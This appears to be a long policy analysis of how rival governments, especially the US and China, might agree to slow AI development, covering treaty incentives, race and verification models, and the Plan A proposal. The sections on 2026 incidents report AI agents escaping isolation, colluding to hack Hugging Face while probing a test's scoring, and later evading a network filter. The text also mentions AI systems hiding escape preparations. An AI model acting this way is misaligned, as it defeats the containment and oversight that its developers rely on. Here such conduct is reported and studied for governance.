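If a threshold is too uncertain to make countries cooperate, a treaty can change their incentives in other ways. In Barrett's models, a treaty as widely accepted and useful as the Montreal Protocol looks almost impossible. Barrett notes that the Montreal Protocol differs from the Kyoto Protocol in an important way, because it restricts trade with countries that stay outside.

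UNEP's text of *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty coming into force. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export the chemicals to non-members either. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals and, unless they objected to the list, stop importing those products from non-members. A non-member could be exempted from these restrictions if its data satisfied the members that it was keeping to the treaty's limits.

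These terms reverse the usual incentive. In the ten-country example, staying outside became more attractive with every country that joined, because outsiders enjoyed the cleaner environment without contributing. Under the Montreal Protocol, every new member also closed another market to outsiders. The threat to ban imports was more credible than a threat to resume polluting, because a ban protected members' own manufacturers from foreign competitors.

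It is hard to say how much of the treaty's success came from these terms. Duncan Brack, who wrote a study of them, reports that the negotiators later disagreed about whether the main aim was to get countries to join or to stop factories moving abroad. Companies could also replace CFCs fairly cheaply, so countries gave up little by joining. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a note for negotiators of a treaty on plastic pollution, discusses similar restrictions as a way to encourage countries to join. It cites the Montreal Protocol and treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste.

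### Climate clubs

A country can leave the Paris Agreement without any contractual penalty, as Pomerleau (2020) notes of the United States in *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club*. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed that a group of countries adopt a common minimum carbon price and charge a duty on imports from all other countries. The duty would apply to all goods at the same rate, so customs officials would not need to work out how much CO2 each product had caused.

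In Nordhaus's simulations, the only stable coalitions that countries formed without a penalty barely cut emissions. With a small trade penalty, a large coalition made deep cuts and remained stable. Peterson reports in *Climate Club*, a policy proposal based on Nordhaus's paper, that a 4% duty was enough for high participation at carbon prices of up to $50 a ton. Higher carbon prices would attract enough members only if new technology made it cheaper to cut emissions.

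For example, suppose a country sells $500 billion of goods a year to club members and bears the whole cost of a 4% duty, or $20 billion. If the carbon price would cost it $15 billion, it joins. Doubling the carbon price would raise that cost to $60 billion and keep the country out, assuming that the doubled price doubles the cut in emissions and that the cost rises with the square of the cut, as in the ten-country example. At the original price, the country would also stay out of a smaller club that buys only $100 billion of its goods, because the duty would then cost it $4 billion. A club therefore needs several large economies to start it.

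One objection is that the duty may break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which generally require members to treat each other's goods equally. Legal Planet's *Should the WTO Run International Climate Policy?* (2015) discussed the WTO's role soon after Nordhaus published his proposal. Outsiders could also retaliate with their own duties, and importers inside the club would pay more for foreign goods, so governments might not apply the duty to a major trading partner. A uniform duty would also press poor countries that have emitted little to accept the same carbon price as rich ones.

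Wide membership may also require less ambitious climate policy. Bourany (2024) models how best to choose a climate club's members, carbon tax and tariff together, trading off a larger club against a higher tax. A club can therefore reduce the conflict between wide membership and ambitious policy but may not remove it.

### What this suggests for AI

None of these studies was about AI, so applying their results to AI is an inference. The closest parallel is the groups that did not know where the threshold was, because nobody knows where the threshold for losing control of AI is. If governments behave like those groups, warnings of catastrophe will not be enough to make rivals hold back, even if every government believes them.

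The experiments also suggest that finding out where the danger begins would help more than determining exactly how bad a catastrophe would be. Tests that identified the abilities a system needs to escape control could make cooperation easier as well as AI safer. But narrowing the uncertainty about the threshold modestly might not help, since groups avoided catastrophe no more often when the threshold lay somewhere within a range of 20 chips than when the range was 100.

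The small number of leading AI developers could make restraint worthwhile even when the threshold is uncertain. Suppose a country loses 8 by holding back and would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Holding back is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 8 percentage points. A country that hosts one of three leading developers might have that much influence, whereas hardly any country does over the climate. Barrett's treaty model also predicts more cooperation in small groups. If only three countries share the problem in FAO's example, all three join, because each gets 1,800 as a member and would get no more by leaving. FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had just four members, as a success.

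A single developer could cause the catastrophe, so if a government is sure that a rival will cross the threshold, its own restraint achieves nothing. If each of five developers has an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do so is 59%. With two developers, it would be 81%.

Governments could copy the Montreal Protocol by denying advanced chips and computing services to countries that refuse to join an AI agreement. As with CFCs, the penalty for staying outside would grow as more suppliers joined. But it would be weakest against a country that can make its own chips, and it might encourage other countries to learn how. The penalty would also have to exceed whatever a country hoped to gain by racing, and a government that expects a decisive military advantage from AI would not give that up to avoid a 4% duty. Trade penalties are therefore more likely to bring smaller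 countries into an agreement that the leading rivals have already accepted than to bring in the rivals themselves.

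## Restraint between rivals: why an agreement can weaken with time

Governments in a race are tempted to free-ride and also fear losing the lead, so even one willing to contribute its full share to safety may refuse to slow down alone. Two rivals can ease this fear by slowing down together, but only while each could still respond in time if the other cheated.

### What makes a race more dangerous

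In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, a model of teams competing to build a transformative AI. In the model, as described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, but if there is a disaster, every team gets nothing.

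Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and the stronger is ahead by 0.3. If neither sees any value in the other's winning, the weaker team drops all its precautions, since that is its only chance of winning. The stronger team can then raise its safety level only to 0.3 without losing its lead, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Now suppose each team values a safe win by the other half as much as its own. The weaker team has no reason to go below 0.3, because winning with a 30% chance of safety is worth no more to it than losing to a team with a 60% chance of safety. The stronger team can choose 0.6 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

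Armstrong and co-authors found that hostility between teams and a larger number of teams can raise the risk, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. They also found that teams take greater risks when they know more about their own and each other's abilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) studied races between countries and found that information can make a race more or less dangerous, because rivals compete harder when they learn they are close and can take more care when they learn they are far apart. They also found that a race is usually more dangerous if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

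*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of catastrophe, however large, won't make rivals wait if the winner gains a large advantage and everyone shares the harm. Suppose a rival will race anyway, with a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which every country loses D. If a second country's entry leaves that chance unchanged, that country expects to lose 0.2D whether it races or waits. Its choice therefore depends only on the prize, however large D is.

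This argument's weak point is its assumption that entering the race adds no danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing increases several risks by leaving less time for caution, and that it makes opponents more likely to race too. If a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40% and expects to gain 10 by racing, it should race only if D is less than 50. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But governments would have to believe that their own racing makes a catastrophe more likely, which is harder to accept than the claim that AI is dangerous.

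### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* tracks a leading country and a follower month by month. The follower starts six months behind and advances by doing its own research and by picking up methods the leader has developed, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

In an invented example, the leader is 60 units ahead and the follower gains 10 units a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from diffusion. At that speed it would need six months to cover 60 units. But if the leader stops, there is less and less to copy. Once the gap has shrunk to 30 units, diffusion brings only 4 units a month, and near the end the follower has little except its own 2. The catch-up time is

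(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a),

where G is the gap, δ the share of it that diffusion closes each month and a the follower's own research. With G at 60, δ at 8/60 and a at 2, this comes to about 12 months. The first half of the gap takes less than four of them and the second half more than eight.

Gan calculates that diffusion must supply 81% of the follower's initial progress, using the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured that share directly. If these assumptions are right, the leader could stop for up to a year without being overtaken. It could also slow down for much longer, because it would never lose its lead if it moved at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone (2 units a month in the invented example).

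But a rival that keeps racing can still cause a catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race between the two countries has an 80% probability of ending in catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the probability falls to 29%. Some of the domestic rules described earlier raise the risk when a rival is racing. A ceiling on the leader's monthly hazard raises the global probability to 97%, and making its companies do research with older models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader late in the race, which gives the follower time to catch up while knowing less about safety.

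These results depend on the assumption that the danger ends for both countries as soon as one of them completes its development. If the follower carries on afterwards, the leader's pause lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%.

### Why the response window shrinks

Suppose the two countries agree to pause and both comply. The gap between their AI systems stays the same, but their data centres keep growing. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year.

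After two years, a follower that secretly broke the agreement could do its own research four times as fast as it could at the start. In the invented example, it would gain 8 units a month from its own research and, at first, another 8 from diffusion, so it would close the 60-unit gap in a little over five months instead of 12. Gan's fuller calculation gives a catch-up time of 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two.

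The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. Inspections that uncover cheating within ten months would protect the leader at first. A year later they would be too slow, even though neither country had broken the agreement and the leader was as far ahead as before.

### When deterrence costs more than it is worth

Gan then asks how much monitoring the two countries would be willing to pay for. The table shows what one country gets before paying for any monitoring.

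| Own choice | If the other country pauses | If the other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These payoffs are calculated from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control of the technology is worth another 4. A country that advances alone gets all 4, and otherwise each country gets 2. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, and 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 if it advances and the other never responds.

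Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. With monitoring, a country caught cheating in time ends up in an open race, which is worth 1.0 to it. If the chance of being caught in time is P, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2P, which is no better than complying once P reaches about 32%. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they are far from certain to catch it in time.

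To reach 32% within a window of w months, they must work intensively enough to uncover an existing secret programme at a rate of 0.383/w a month. Monitoring costs each country 27 times that rate. Neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference between pausing together and racing. The shortest window that both will pay to protect is therefore

27 × 0.383 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 6.89 months.

| Months since the pause began | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Would both pay? |
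|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold through month 31.8. The calculation stops there because a country that cheated later could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, when the planned pause ends at month 36. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never begin the pause. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the agreement would hold only through month 10.9. The countries could extend the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5 by also committing to the same amount of safety research and checking that it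 is done, since a safer pause is worth more to both.

### How firm these dates are

The figure of month 18.9 comes from an illustrative calculation, and other reasonable inputs would change it substantially. There is no evidence of how much governments value survival or control. The probabilities of catastrophe used in the payoffs are also less extreme than those in Gan's scenario, where the risk is 80% under racing and 2.3% under a compliant 36-month pause.

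With those harsher figures, the leader's threat to restart would not be credible, because the leader would rather stay paused than answer cheating by joining such a deadly race. The threat could deter cheating only after safety research had made racing less dangerous. The agreement would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If racing is much less dangerous than in this case, cooperation is worth less, so the countries will pay less for monitoring. With a 28% risk from racing, the agreement lasts only a few days, or 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

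The 32% detection rate also gives weak protection, because a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Even if the rate deters governments that calculate their chances correctly, that may not be enough when a single success could lead to catastrophe. Reducing that chance to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which at the start of the pause would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it would be willing to pay.

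Rivals that are more alike have even less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two were equal in capability, any secret advance would immediately put the country that cheated ahead. An agreement could then last only if a small lead was not decisive. It would hold until month 12.4 if a country needed the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, but there would be no agreement if it needed six.

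Gan leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that nobody had broken, and repeated renewals, which might make an agreement easier to keep. The finding that the window shrinks during the pause is firmer, because it holds in every variation that starts with a window. A treaty with a fixed deadline for detecting cheating will therefore offer less protection every year.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China might reach such an agreement. Unlike the group's earlier *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the two governments act decisively. Under the recommended course, Plan A, they agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers do not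 think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but think they can delay it until the world is ready.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by the Astral Codex Ten blogger, who contributed to the scenario, outlines the bargain. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side could audit. From the early 2030s they would raise a shared limit on AI capability. China might accept because it has similar fears about AI and is currently behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

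A five-year pause under Plan A would be more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. Gan's figures in months do not apply directly to Plan A, because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, while Plan A's begins at a much higher level of AI capability. Plan A would also make the two countries nearly equal in capability, which tends to shorten the response window.

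However, a country that cheated under Plan A would have very few chips to do it with. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. In Gan's model, a programme with the other 1.5% would do research at about 12% of the speed it could reach with all of them (the square root of 0.015), so work that would take one year with the country's entire stock would take about eight. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that a hidden programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If inspectors missed 15% of the chips instead, the same year's work would take only about two and a half years in Gan's model. The length of the response window therefore depends heavily on how completely the two countries can count chips.

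Plan A also tries to limit the damage if the agreement collapses. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, explains that computing power built after the deal would then be destroyed. Each country might hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres, or both might build their new data centres in third countries, where either could destroy them without starting a war. This would address the build-up of computing power during a pause, which causes Gan's shrinking window. It would also require each government to let its main rival disable some of its most valuable property.

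Astral Codex Ten does not expect the agreement to last indefinitely. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and algorithms will also improve until a dangerous system no longer needs a huge data centre, and inspectors could then miss a few scattered computers. Plan A therefore aims to finish the necessary safety research within a decade or two.

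Critics replying to the AI Futures Project think even that is optimistic. One reader argued that somebody may discover a far more efficient way for AI to learn, which would make limits on data centres useless, and wanted to restrict the publication of AI research. The project answered that Plan A already tries to slow such discoveries and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the danger. Another reader pointed out that if officials from both countries were present in all the leading laboratories, both governments would learn of the discovery despite the secrecy, and each could use it without the other knowing.

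### What inspectors would have to establish

To verify a pause, each government has to know how many advanced chips the other has, where they are and what they are used for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. A country can use some of these methods without its rival's permission, while others require access to the rival's sites or special rules for hardware.

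According to the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), inspectors could verify, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and use. Some agreements would require more detailed checks. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a group that builds tools for such checks, gives the examples of confirming that a company's internal research uses a specific model that has passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data.

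Closer checks on compliance also reveal more secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that verification under its draft treaty could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead, but it considers a race more dangerous.

Estimates of the preparation time are fairly short. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one approach, they would build special-purpose devices and install them in the data centres. Astral Codex Ten reports that the technology for Plan A would take one to two years to get ready. The interview with Kokotajlo puts the initial hardware cost in the single-digit billions and the increase in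 the cost of each new data centre at 0.1–1%.

For Plan A's agreement to be verifiable from January 2029, a two-year programme has to start by January 2027, and a three-year programme should have started in January 2026. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### Talks between the United States and China

That dialogue dates from September 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. They also agreed to create a channel for AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). The White House said they would call the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

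After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their governments emphasised different things. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed military AI decisions should involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese account was broader. The state-owned Global Times reported that Xi called for the countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

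Keeping humans involved in military decisions could prevent an AI system from starting a war, but it would not slow the development of more capable systems. Neither outlet's account mentions inspections or a limit on training. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* says the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

The United States has also insisted on keeping its freedom to develop AI. In September 2025, its representative told the UN Security Council that the country rejected global governance of AI by international bodies. After the September 2026 summit, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

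Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said the United States would also restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

In Gan's model, such controls can both help and hurt an agreement. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time by 1.3 months, which gives the leader longer to respond to cheating. Halving diffusion, for example by protecting algorithms from theft, adds 2.9 months. But if controls make the leader more likely to win a race, the follower may gain less from an agreement and have more reason to break it. When the leader expects a race to give it 55% of the control instead of 50%, the last date for cooperation moves from month 18.9 to month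 10.8. The controls could also make China less willing to negotiate.

The current contacts depend heavily on Trump and Xi. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump as saying there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, shortly before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Under Plan A, the two countries would sign their agreement in 2029. Trump's term ends in January of that year, so his successor would probably have to conclude it.

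## Which events and thresholds set action off

The United States and China would sign an agreement like Plan A only if something convinced both governments that the danger justifies what they would give up. That could be a warning event, which is a visible incident short of catastrophe that makes the risk harder to deny.

Such an event leads to action only if somebody notices it, takes it as a sign of worse to come, and feels safe acting on it because enough other people agree. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding, all three would succeed only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). In the earlier example, waiting was better than acting at once only if the chance of a timely warning was above 85%. To reach that threshold, each step would have to succeed about 95% of the time.

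### Students in a smoky room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent.

| Who was in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

If the three students in each group had behaved as they would have alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each student tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

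Groups respond better when the danger is obvious. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a review of earlier studies which found that other people's presence does not discourage bystanders from helping in violent or dangerous emergencies, and can encourage them. In security camera footage of public violence from three countries, somebody intervened in nine out of ten incidents. The danger from AI is less obvious, since people can still argue about whether it exists.

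In a street fight, only one bystander needs to step in. If ten bystanders each have an independent 21% chance of intervening, at least one will do so about 90% of the time. But slowing AI development would require nearly all the leading developers to act.

### Yudkowsky's argument that no alarm will sound

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of one of the first AI safety research institutes, used the smoke experiment to explain why people were not preparing for AGI. He thinks people hesitate to leave because they are afraid of looking foolish, although they believe they are unsure whether there is a fire. Smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm is, yet people find it easier to leave when they hear the alarm. An alarm removes their fear because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else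 has heard it too.

He predicted that nothing would do the same for AGI, because people could dispute every sign of it. The impressive tasks that machines master first tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mainly that a machine could play chess well without much general intelligence. A sceptic can argue that each new achievement also requires little general intelligence.

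Even the people closest to a breakthrough may fail to predict it. Yudkowsky notes that Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped build the first aeroplane. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he produced one three years later.

Yudkowsky once attended a panel where prominent AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One predicted that no program would reach 80% on a test of common-sense language understanding, where the best score was then between 50% and 60%. Within a few months, a program had reached about 70%. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that most of the panel had no real model behind their confidence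 about the more distant future.

Some leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when a system seemed really intelligent in conversation. Yudkowsky objected that these signs would appear only at the very end of AGI's development, so anyone who waited for them would have no time to prepare.

### Grace's reply

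Grace (2021) agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubts that fire alarms solve the problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even when a fire alarm rang. In 1979 a fire in a British Woolworths store killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had been reluctant to leave their meals. If people often ignore alarms, hearing one cannot assure anyone that everyone else will take it seriously.

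Grace thinks concern usually grows step by step. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and the group becomes more worried or relaxes. She knows of no single alarm that made everyone take ozone depletion, climate change or the first genetic engineering experiments seriously, yet people acted on all of them. The bombing of Hiroshima came closest to such an alarm, but Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki. On this view, people worried about AI should add to the evidence, speak up early and make it easier for others to do so.

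Grace's account fits the history of ozone and climate policy better than Yudkowsky's does, but gradual persuasion is slow. Recognition alone took 11 years for ozone and 13 for climate change, and Grace says the process does not look obviously up to the challenge of AI.

She also points out that people build fire alarms. Somebody decides in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone must do when it rings. Writing that rule long before any fire does not make a person look frightened, and neither does following it. The alarm works as part of a wider fire safety system. Nielsen notes that, as of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including safer materials, building rules and detection.

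### Voters reward relief more than preparation

Even after enough people recognise a danger, elected politicians still need a reason to spend money on it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending in US counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing before one. When relief payments doubled before an election, the party's share of the vote rose by only about half a percentage point on average.

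Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparation prevents more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. A president who spent money on preparation could still expect no extra votes for it.

They suggest several reasons. Relief mostly goes directly to individuals, whereas flood defences protect everyone in an area. The next disaster may come after the president has left office. And nobody can see the damage that preparation prevented.

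Voters may not be as short-sighted as this suggests. In 2019 the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty used a formal model to show that voters would reward relief over prevention if they were unsure how well prevention worked. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study that found more public interest in preparation than researchers had recognised, and says legislators could win votes by responding to it. But people can want flood defences without noticing which politician built them, so this finding does not contradict the election results.

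### What a disaster changes, and for how long

Living through a disaster does not necessarily make people want to prepare for the next one. Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino found that Americans with medium or high exposure to natural disasters were no more willing to support spending on preparation than those with little exposure.

Weather changes beliefs about the climate only slightly. Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin found in 2012 that for every 3 degrees Fahrenheit the past week was warmer than normal, Americans were about one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming. David Konisky and colleagues (2016) found that people who had recently experienced extreme weather were modestly more concerned about climate change, but that older events made no difference.

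A nearby disaster can have a larger effect on votes. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger (2020) studied Californian ballot measures that would protect the climate at some cost to voters. Support was 5 to 6 percentage points higher among people living within 5 kilometres of a recent wildfire, but the effect had almost vanished at 15 kilometres. It was concentrated in Democratic areas and close to zero in Republican ones, so the fires mainly raised support in places where people already believed in climate change.

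Voters' gratitude for disaster relief lasts longer, but it also fades. Bechtel and Hainmueller found that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised the main governing party's vote by 7 percentage points in the affected areas that year. About a quarter of this gain remained in 2005, and none in 2009. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, governments will have a few years at most to pass laws while the public is alarmed, and they will find it hardest to persuade people who never believed in the danger.

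American concern about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 and was still high in 2025. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. The jump came in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a popular product probably did more to cause it than any accident. The question covers every kind of worry about AI, including jobs and misinformation, and all four surveys took place before the incidents of 2026.

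### The break-ins of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

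On 30 July Anthropic, another leading AI company, disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly. The earliest test was in April. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

Some later actions were clearly connected to the incidents. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face. Both companies also paused some of their work, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the break-in. The US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies became public on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it would be a mistake to infer from the announcement date that the inquiry was a reaction.

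The largest change came on 12 September, 58 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how leaders of the four biggest AI developers endorsed slower development within nine hours. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, published an essay warning that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then supported it. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

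Amodei warned of something like the July break-ins on a much larger scale, so they plausibly influenced him and the others. But Berkowitz explains the change mainly by politics. Data centres were unpopular, predictions of doom had frightened people, and legislators thought restricting AI would win them votes in the midterm elections, which were 51 days away. The companies might avoid stricter rules written by others if they slowed down voluntarily. The break-ins probably added to pressure that was already growing, as in Grace's account, but nobody can say how much of the change they caused.

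### Are warning events enough?

An AI developer can cause a catastrophe unintentionally, by releasing or merely testing a system it wrongly believes to be safe. This weakens the optimists' argument that nobody would release a catastrophically dangerous system after a series of worsening incidents. Optimists point out that rival states did not use nuclear weapons in every war where doing so might have brought a temporary advantage, but leaders know what a nuclear weapon will do if they launch it.

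The events of 2026 give the optimists some support. Within two months, companies that had competed fiercely agreed in public that development should slow down, whereas recognising the dangers of CFCs took years. Yudkowsky also seems to have overestimated how much fear of embarrassment would keep people from voicing alarm, since the head of a leading company can now say that a disaster may be months away and his main rivals will agree.

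His prediction that every sign would remain open to dispute has held up better. METR concluded that the agents acted mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. An alarmed reader can point out that hundreds of agents cooperated in a crime to do so, while a sceptic can answer that agents in a hacking test could be expected to hack. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, replied to the four leaders that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were either an attempt to shape regulation in their favour or an election trick. According to Berkowitz, nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

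A company can also respond to a warning by repairing only the fault that caused it. OpenAI strengthened its controls after the summer's incidents, but on 20 September an agent in training got around its network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. This second escape was much less serious than the first, and OpenAI responded with a broader pause. Still, the escape showed that the earlier repairs had not solved the general problem of containing capable agents.

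Even a warning that everybody accepts may come too late. If Amodei's earliest date were right, an internet takeover could happen in March 2027, eight months after the attack on Hugging Face. The technology to verify Plan A would take one to two years to prepare, so work begun on the day of the attack would not be finished in time. The same warning would leave enough time if the takeover were five years away.

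A warning event may also never come. The agents of 2026 left thousands of messages that investigators could read, but a more capable system trying to escape would have a reason to hide its preparations. The most dangerous systems could therefore produce the fewest visible incidents.

### Deciding the trigger in advance

Rules that fix the trigger in advance can avoid some of these problems. For AI, such rules usually specify a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a developer must have in place once a model crosses it. In the earlier hypothetical case of a 14-year response, negotiations took four years. If the parties had finished negotiating before the warning came, the response would have taken ten years and met the 12-year deadline.

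In 2023, Anthropic published one of the first policies of this kind, promising to pause developing more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Several thresholds have since worked roughly as intended. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards its policy required. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and gave only a small group of testers access to that ability in full. In both cases, the company could follow its rule and still release the model.

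In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

Anthropic's pledge to pause failed because the company made it when the drawbacks of pausing were remote, and by 2026 a pause could have handed the lead to a rival that had promised less. Anthropic had also set its own trigger, measured its own models and kept the right to change the rule at any time, and it faced no outside penalty for continuing.

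In his September essay, Amodei applied similar reasoning to countries. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian states, mainly China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. A trigger that bound all leading developers would remove much of this problem, but one that applied across countries would need inspections like those in Plan A.

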